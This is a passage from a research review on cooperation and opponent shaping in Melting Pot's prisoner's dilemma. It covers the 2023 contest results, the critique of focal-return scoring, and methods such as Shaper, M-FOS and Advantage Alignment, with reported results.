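The winning team, Marlshmallows, wrote a fixed set of rules for each game instead of using learning agents. According to the *Appendix for the Melting Pot Contest 2023 Report*, its agent for the prisoner's dilemma goes to the nearest resource, preferring red and taking green only if no red is in sight. After collecting two of either colour, the agent approaches the nearest player that is ready to interact. These rules do not depend on a partner's past actions.

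Other leading teams leaned towards cooperation:

- Tess-v1 trained its agents with an extra reward of 30 for interacting as a cooperator and a penalty for collecting red.
- Monkey_king wrote rules for an agent that collects five resources before seeking a partner, cooperates at first, and switches to red for good after repeated defections.
- MeltingTeam rewarded only mutual cooperation during training. It also penalised agents for taking more than one resource, because some had been emptying the map and leaving others with nothing to play with.
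- Rookie made each agent a pure cooperator or a pure defector from the moment it appeared. Its defectors could not start an interaction, which was meant to protect their teammates.

MeltingTeam chose cooperation because it generally gave a higher focal score than pure defection, a result that agrees with the 2022 baselines. Both MeltingTeam and Rookie wanted to cooperate with their own agents and defect against the rest, but they could not find a reliable way to tell the two groups of agents apart.

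Trivedi and colleagues then used a statistical model to estimate separate abilities for eight of the teams, such as skill in each game and skill as a visitor, from each team's 51 scenario scores. All eight had low estimated skill at the prisoner's dilemma, and the overall winner had the lowest. The model predicted scores not used to fit it more accurately than a team's average did, with a mean squared error of 0.025 compared with 0.042. But 51 scores are few for estimating eight abilities, so the evidence that the teams were generally weak at the prisoner's dilemma is stronger than the evidence for any precise ranking of them.

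The contest winner's result in this game is consistent with its preference for red, which would provoke grim reciprocators and hurt its own agents in resident tests. The team still won the contest because its strong results in other games made up for this one. Trivedi and colleagues concluded that ranking teams separately in each game would have prevented this.

Hong (2026), in *One Policy, Infinite NPCs*, trained a single policy to act out written personality descriptions and ran it in the Repeated form and two other Melting Pot games. The main measure was how well a program could identify an agent's personality from its play. With 12 personalities to choose from, the program was right 3.4 to 4.9 times as often as chance, but it never identified the personalities left out of training. These figures measure how recognisable the personalities were, so they cannot be compared with the focal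 scores of the baselines or the contest.

### The objection that the score rewards exploitation

Trivedi and colleagues define cooperative intelligence as the ability to achieve one's goals in ways that also promote social welfare, but the contest ranked teams by focal return alone. In a prisoner's dilemma, focal return can rise while social welfare falls. When a visitor in the 2021 game defects against a full cooperator instead of cooperating, its score improves because its own reward rises from 3 to 4, even though the pair's total falls from 6 to 4.

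Agapiou and colleagues defend focal return as a measure that works in every game of the suite. The total reward of all players does not, because it is always zero in a zero-sum game and so cannot separate good agents from bad ones. This is a good reason to use focal return for comparisons across the suite, but a weaker reason to use it alone in the prisoner's dilemma, where total reward varies with how the agents behave.

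Another defence is that the tests should be judged together. A population that defects against everyone does well as a visitor to cooperators but badly in the universalization test, and Leibo and colleagues conclude that agents will need to balance selfishness and prosociality according to circumstances to succeed across the suite. The tests also usefully show whether cooperators can protect themselves, which the prosocial populations of 2021 plainly could not. But how much the suite rewards selfishness or prosociality depends on which tests the designers include. In three of the seven tests from 2021, a lone visitor meets bots that begin by cooperating, which helped agents that seem to have defected against everybody come out ahead.

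Better agents would not necessarily remove the problem. A population whose members could recognise each other would score highest by cooperating among themselves and exploiting strangers wherever this went unpunished. Contest entrants did something similar in Territory: Rooms, a game about claiming walls, where two focal agents eliminated the only background agent and then divided the territory. Trivedi and colleagues found that teams whose focal agents earned high returns often left the background agents with poor ones, especially if the teams had written their agents' rules by hand.

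Leibo and colleagues had anticipated such side effects and proposed also measuring the background players' average return and how equal their returns are. The average return was generally higher when they played with prosocial agents. Equality is calculated as one minus the Gini coefficient, a standard measure of inequality. It would not be enough by itself, because a visitor that exploited all seven background players to the same degree would leave them perfectly equal, though the harm would show in their average return. After the contest, Trivedi and colleagues recommended judging future entries by several measures of welfare.

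## Shaper: influencing how a co-player learns

### From LOLA to the Good Shepherd

A naive learner adapts to whatever its partner does, so the partner can affect what it learns. Opponent shaping means acting with that effect in mind. Foerster and colleagues began this line of work with Learning with Opponent-Learning Awareness, or LOLA. A LOLA agent predicts a naive co-player's next learning step and chooses its own policy to do well after that step. It maximises V₁(θ₁, θ₂ + Δθ₂) instead of V₁(θ₁, θ₂), where V₁ is its expected reward, θ₁ and θ₂ are its own and its co-player's policies, and Δθ₂ is the predicted step. Pairs of LOLA agents learned tit-for-tat where pairs of naive learners defected. But Garcia Segura, Hailes and Musolesi (2025) point out in *Opponent Shaping in LLM Agents* that LOLA needs to know the co-player's learning rule and considers only the immediate effect on it. Model-Free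 Opponent Shaping (M-FOS), from 2022, instead treats the co-player's whole course of learning as one long game and learns by trial and error how to get high reward over all of it. It has one network that plays and another that adjusts the first between episodes. The Good Shepherd (GS), from the same year, uses a single network with no memory, whose policy stays fixed while the co-player learns.

### Why the CoinGame was too easy

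Earlier work had tested GS only on matrix games. M-FOS also had early results on the CoinGame, in which a blue and an orange player move around a small grid collecting blue and orange coins. A player gains 1 point for taking any coin, but if the coin is the other player's colour, the other player loses 2 points. Players cooperate by leaving each other's coins alone.

Khan and colleagues found that GS exploited naive learners in this game about as well as Shaper did. GS scored 5.4 points per episode to its co-player's −4.2, and Shaper scored 4.6 to −3.4. Surprisingly, GS can punish a past defection without memory, because the current state often reveals it. A new coin appears as soon as a player takes one, so if both players and a coin are on the same square, the players have almost certainly just gone for the same coin, and one of them was taking the other's colour. Chance produces this arrangement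 only 0.12% of the time, and only at the start of an episode.

Another problem with the CoinGame was that trained agents collected the coins so quickly that a beginner could not reach enough of them to learn anything. A high score could therefore mean that an agent had prevented its co-player from learning, rather than influenced what it learned. Centring each agent's view on itself solved this. Khan and colleagues recommend checking, in any game, that a beginner can still learn against a skilled opponent.

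Prisoner's Dilemma in the Matrix, with its limited view and slower way of cooperating, promised a harder test.

### How Shaper learns

Shaper is a single recurrent network, which means that it carries a set of numbers, its hidden state, from one step to the next as a memory. On the 8-by-8 grid, it trains in trials of 500 episodes, each 128 steps long:

1. A new co-player starts with a random policy, and Shaper starts with an empty memory.
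2. The two play an episode. Shaper's memory changes as it plays, but its parameters do not.
3. The co-player updates its policy to earn more reward. Its memory is then cleared, while Shaper keeps its own.
4. They play the remaining episodes in the same way.
5. Shaper's parameters change only now, to increase its total reward over the whole trial.

Because the total includes later episodes, Shaper can benefit from accepting less reward early on if this leads the co-player to a policy that gives Shaper more later.

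Khan and colleagues distinguish two kinds of information that such an agent can remember. History is what has happened so far in the current episode, which the agent needs to reward or punish its co-player's last move. Context is what has happened across the episodes of a trial, which shows how the co-player is changing. M-FOS divides these between its two networks, while Shaper holds both in one hidden state.

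Khan and colleagues updated Shaper with evolution strategies. They made 1,000 variants of the network by adding random noise to its parameters, ran each variant through a trial, and moved the parameters towards the variants that earned the most reward. The method needs only each variant's total reward, so it works well with very long trials, but it takes a lot of computation. A thousand generations of 1,000 variants, each playing 64,000 steps, comes to at least 64 billion steps, whereas Leibo and colleagues trained their agents for a billion steps in 2021. Training took about five days on eight GPUs.

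The co-player learns from many copies of the game running in parallel, but Shaper has a separate memory in each copy. Shaper therefore blends each memory with the average of them all. In matrix games, this averaging made M-FOS learn faster in the prisoner's dilemma but made no significant difference to Shaper.

### Results on the grid and in the matrix game

For the final tests, Khan and colleagues fixed the parameters of each trained agent and had it play a trial against a new naive learner. The table gives average rewards per episode over 100 runs.

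| Agent | Own reward | Co-player's reward | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shaper | 22.4 | 21.5 | 43.9 |
| GS | 16.2 | 24.4 | 40.5 |
| M-FOS, trained by evolution | 15.5 | 23.9 | 39.4 |
| M-FOS, trained by reinforcement learning | 7.4 | 7.3 | 14.7 |
| Naive learner, trained and then fixed | 6.3 | 7.0 | 13.3 |
| Naive learner, still learning | 5.6 | 5.6 | 11.1 |

Shaper and its co-player each earned about four times as much as naive learners playing each other. GS and M-FOS trained by evolution also raised the total a lot, but their co-players got most of the total. Since the player with the greener inventory earns less, these agents must have cooperated more than their co-players did. Shaper's main advantage over them is that it kept about half of the total.

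The training method mattered at least as much as the agent's design. Training M-FOS with evolution instead of reinforcement learning raised its reward by 8.1, and replacing M-FOS with Shaper added another 6.9. Khan and colleagues give no result for Shaper trained with reinforcement learning, so its simpler design may help only with evolution.

In the plain repeated prisoner's dilemma, by contrast, Shaper extorted its co-player. Mutual cooperation gives each player −1 and mutual defection gives each −2. If only one player defects, the defector gets 0 and the cooperator gets −3. Shaper averaged −0.1 per step and its co-player −2.8. The co-player could have guaranteed itself −2 by always defecting, so Shaper had led it to a policy worse than the mutual defection that naive learners usually reach. M-FOS also extorted its co-player (−0.6 against −2.3), while GS had a much smaller advantage (−1.0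 against −1.3).

Shaper maximises only its own reward in both games, so its near-equal result on the grid does not mean that it values fairness. The difference may arise because players in the matrix game have to play every round, whereas on the grid they can interact only after both have picked up a resource. A co-player that earned nothing from interacting might stop collecting resources, which would reduce Shaper's reward too. Khan and colleagues note that this gives shaping agents an incentive to speed up their co-players' learning, but they did not test whether it explains the more equal rewards.

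### Teaching or control of supply?

Khan and colleagues report that Shaper begins by picking up almost everything on the map. In the first 20 episodes it collects about 3.5 resources before each interaction, especially red ones, which leaves mostly green ones for the co-player. The co-player then holds mostly green when the two interact and receives some reward, so its learning algorithm makes it more likely to collect green. Shaper presumably has to hold some green too, because under Melting Pot's payoffs an all-green player earns nothing from an all-red one.

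Later in the trial, the cooperate share is about 0.4 for Shaper and 0.6 for its co-player, compared with 0.1 for naive learners. With these shares and the payoffs of the 2021 game, Shaper would earn 2.4 per interaction and its co-player 1.6, while two naive learners would earn 1.2 each. The measured increase is larger. Shaper and its co-player earn almost equal rewards, about four times those of naive learners. Different payoffs or more frequent interactions could account for the difference between the calculated and measured rewards.

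The co-player may have learned to prefer green, or it may collect green simply because Shaper has taken the red. Khan and colleagues checked that the co-player was at least able to learn. It collected about 2 resources per interaction, compared with 1.5 for a naive learner playing another naive learner. When they extended the trials to 1,000 episodes, Shaper earned 21.9 and the co-player 22.4, so the extra time did not lead the pair back to mutual defection. Skill at collecting does not explain the result, since a beginner facing a fully trained naive learner earned only 7.0.

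These checks rule out the problem seen in CoinGame, where the co-player gets too few resources to learn. They don't show what the co-player would do if red were plentiful. Shaper still collects about three of every five resources late in the trial, so it may be limiting the supply throughout. One could test this by moving the co-player to a full map with a different partner and counting how many of each resource it collects. If the co-player went back to collecting red, Shaper's influence would depend on controlling the supply, which would be harder on the Repeated form's larger map.

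### How much memory contributes

GS has no memory, but the total reward with it was 40.5, compared with 43.9 with Shaper. Relative to two naive learners, whose total was 11.1, GS achieved about 90% of Shaper's gain in total reward and 63% of its gain in own reward. Khan and colleagues judged the CoinGame unsuitable partly because GS did so well there. By the same standard, this game is a better test of whether an agent can secure a good share for itself than of whether cooperation requires memory. Memory doesn't fully explain even the difference in own reward, because Shaper's network is also larger, with 21,896 parameters compared with 3,892 for GS.

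The experiments that removed parts of Shaper's memory used only matrix games:

- In the repeated prisoner's dilemma, the co-player stopped learning after two episodes. The best response was then to stop shaping it and exploit its fixed policy. Shaper averaged −0.8 per step, and an agent without context −1.25.
- In matching pennies, one player wins a point if both choose the same side of a coin, and the other wins it if they differ. With episodes of two rounds, Shaper won 0.5 points per round, but a version whose memory was cleared after each episode won nothing. With episodes of 100 rounds, both versions won 0.5.

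So context helped when episodes were short, but history was enough when they were long. The same experiment was not run on the grid, where episodes last 128 steps, so it is unclear whether Shaper needs to remember earlier episodes there. The clearest evidence that memory helps on the grid comes from a version with the payoffs of matching pennies, where an agent can win only by predicting its opponent. In that version, Shaper averaged 0.14, M-FOS trained by evolution 0.11 and GS zero.

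The comparison with GS also depends on a number that the paper reports inconsistently. The average reward of GS's co-player is 24.4 in one table, with a standard deviation of 0.8, but its median is 6.8 in another. The mean and median of the same data cannot differ by more than one standard deviation. Even if the 0.8 were a standard error, the standard deviation over 100 runs would be about 8, which is still smaller than the gap. At least one figure must therefore be wrong or come from different runs. The higher one is more likely to be right, because GS's co-player earned 25.4 in the extended trials. If the lower one were right, the total reward with GS would be about half of Shaper's, and memory would look far more important.

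### Unfamiliar partners

All the main results are for naive learners, the kind of co-player Shaper trained with. Khan and colleagues also tuned the co-player's learning rate and the weight it gives to future rewards, so they may have ended up with co-players that were easier than usual to shape.

They also paired the trained agents with each other, with no further changes to anyone's parameters. These are the average rewards per episode over five runs:

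| Pair | Rewards |
|---|---|
| Shaper and GS | 28.6 and 20.2 |
| Shaper and Shaper | 16.5 each |
| M-FOS and M-FOS | 16.3 each |
| Shaper and M-FOS | 7.3 and 5.1 |
| GS and M-FOS | 1.9 and 1.4 |
| GS and GS | 0 each |

Khan and colleagues suggest that Shaper's policies are more robust, since it earned more than GS and M-FOS when paired with each. But Shaper and M-FOS together earned only 12.4, barely more than two naive learners, although each does well with a copy of itself. Their ways of cooperating seem incompatible. Two copies of GS earned nothing, probably because they never interacted. Melting Pot's scenarios test for this kind of failure with unfamiliar partners, but Shaper has not been tested on them.

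### Later work on shaping

The later shaping studies described here used other games. *Robust and Diverse Multi-Agent Learning via Rational Policy Gradient* (2025) reused the grid under the name STORM, but with a coordination payoff instead of the prisoner's dilemma. When two players interact, the game draws one coin at random from each player's collection and gives both players a reward of 1 if the colours match and 0 otherwise.

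*Leading the Pack* (Souly, Willi et al., 2023) extended Shaper to matrix games with three to five players. A single Shaper exploited its co-players in every three-player game, but its advantage shrank as the number of players grew. In the prisoner's dilemma, total welfare was highest when about a third of the players were Shapers. When Shapers were in the majority, they exploited the remaining naive learners so heavily that welfare fell. The paper left the grid games to future work.

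*Multi-agent cooperation through learning-aware policy gradients* (Meulemans, Kobayashi and colleagues, 2024) replaced evolution with a gradient method that credits each action with its effect on the co-player's later episodes. In the repeated prisoner's dilemma, agents that trained only against naive learners learned to extort them. When two such agents then trained against each other, they learned to cooperate. Groups of only shaping agents kept defecting against each other, while groups that mixed shaping agents with naive learners reached cooperation. Shaper trained only with naive learners, so these findings fit its extortion in the matrix game better than its near-equal rewards on the grid. Meulemans and colleagues also tested their method on CleanUp-lite, a two-player game adapted from Melting Pot in which players must clean a river for apples to grow. Their agents cooperated with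 each other and got naive learners to do more of the cleaning.

Advantage Alignment, which Duque, Aghajohari and colleagues (2024) introduced in *Advantage Alignment Algorithms*, does without trials. It uses each player's advantage, meaning how much better an action is than what the player expected on average. An ordinary learner strengthens an action in proportion to its own advantage A¹. Advantage Alignment uses

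A¹ₜ + βγ (Σₖ﹤ₜ γᵗ⁻ᵏ A¹ₖ) A²ₜ

where A² is the co-player's advantage, γ discounts distant steps and β sets the strength of the shaping. If things have recently gone well for the agent, the added term favours actions that help the co-player. If they have gone badly, it favours actions that hurt the co-player. In the repeated prisoner's dilemma, this produced behaviour close to tit-for-tat.

Duque and colleagues also trained agents from pixels in Commons Harvest Open, a seven-player Melting Pot game in which players must avoid overpicking apples, and evaluated them in its test scenarios. On a scale where a random agent scores 0 and an exploiter baseline scores 1, their best agent out of ten training runs averaged 1.63, and no other method exceeded 0.94. Shaping can therefore work in a full Melting Pot game, although this method, unlike Shaper, needs the co-players' rewards during training.

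Other researchers have applied shaping to language models. Garcia Segura and colleagues adapted Shaper to Gemma 2 2B, a small open model, by adding a running count of past outcomes to its prompt as a memory. In the repeated prisoner's dilemma, the shaping model earned 3.96 per round and its co-player 0.10, whereas two ordinary learners earned 1.00 each. In the repeated stag hunt, shaping raised both players' reward from 1.30 to 3.96. *Learning Robust Social Strategies with Large Language Models* (Piche, Muqeeth and colleagues, 2025) found that ordinary reinforcement learning made several language models greedy in a repeated prisoner's dilemma and two bargaining games. Models trained with Advantage Alignment cooperated and resisted exploitation.

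Two studies from 2026 question the design that Shaper inherited from M-FOS. In *Multi-agent cooperation through in-context co-player inference*, Weis, Wołczyk and colleagues (2026) argue that there is no need to divide agents into naive learners and shapers. Their agents learned to cooperate in the repeated prisoner's dilemma by training half the time with each other and half with randomly chosen fixed policies, without being told which was which. The agents fell back to mutual defection when the researchers removed the fixed policies or revealed the partner's identity.

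In *Discovering Update Rules for Opponent Shaping in General-Sum Games*, Lee, Wang and colleagues (2026) object that Shaper's way of learning is built into a network that has to be retrained for every game. They trained a separate learning rule that uses only an agent's own experience and payoffs. This rule had the highest average score in a tournament of shaping methods across four matrix games and the CoinGame.
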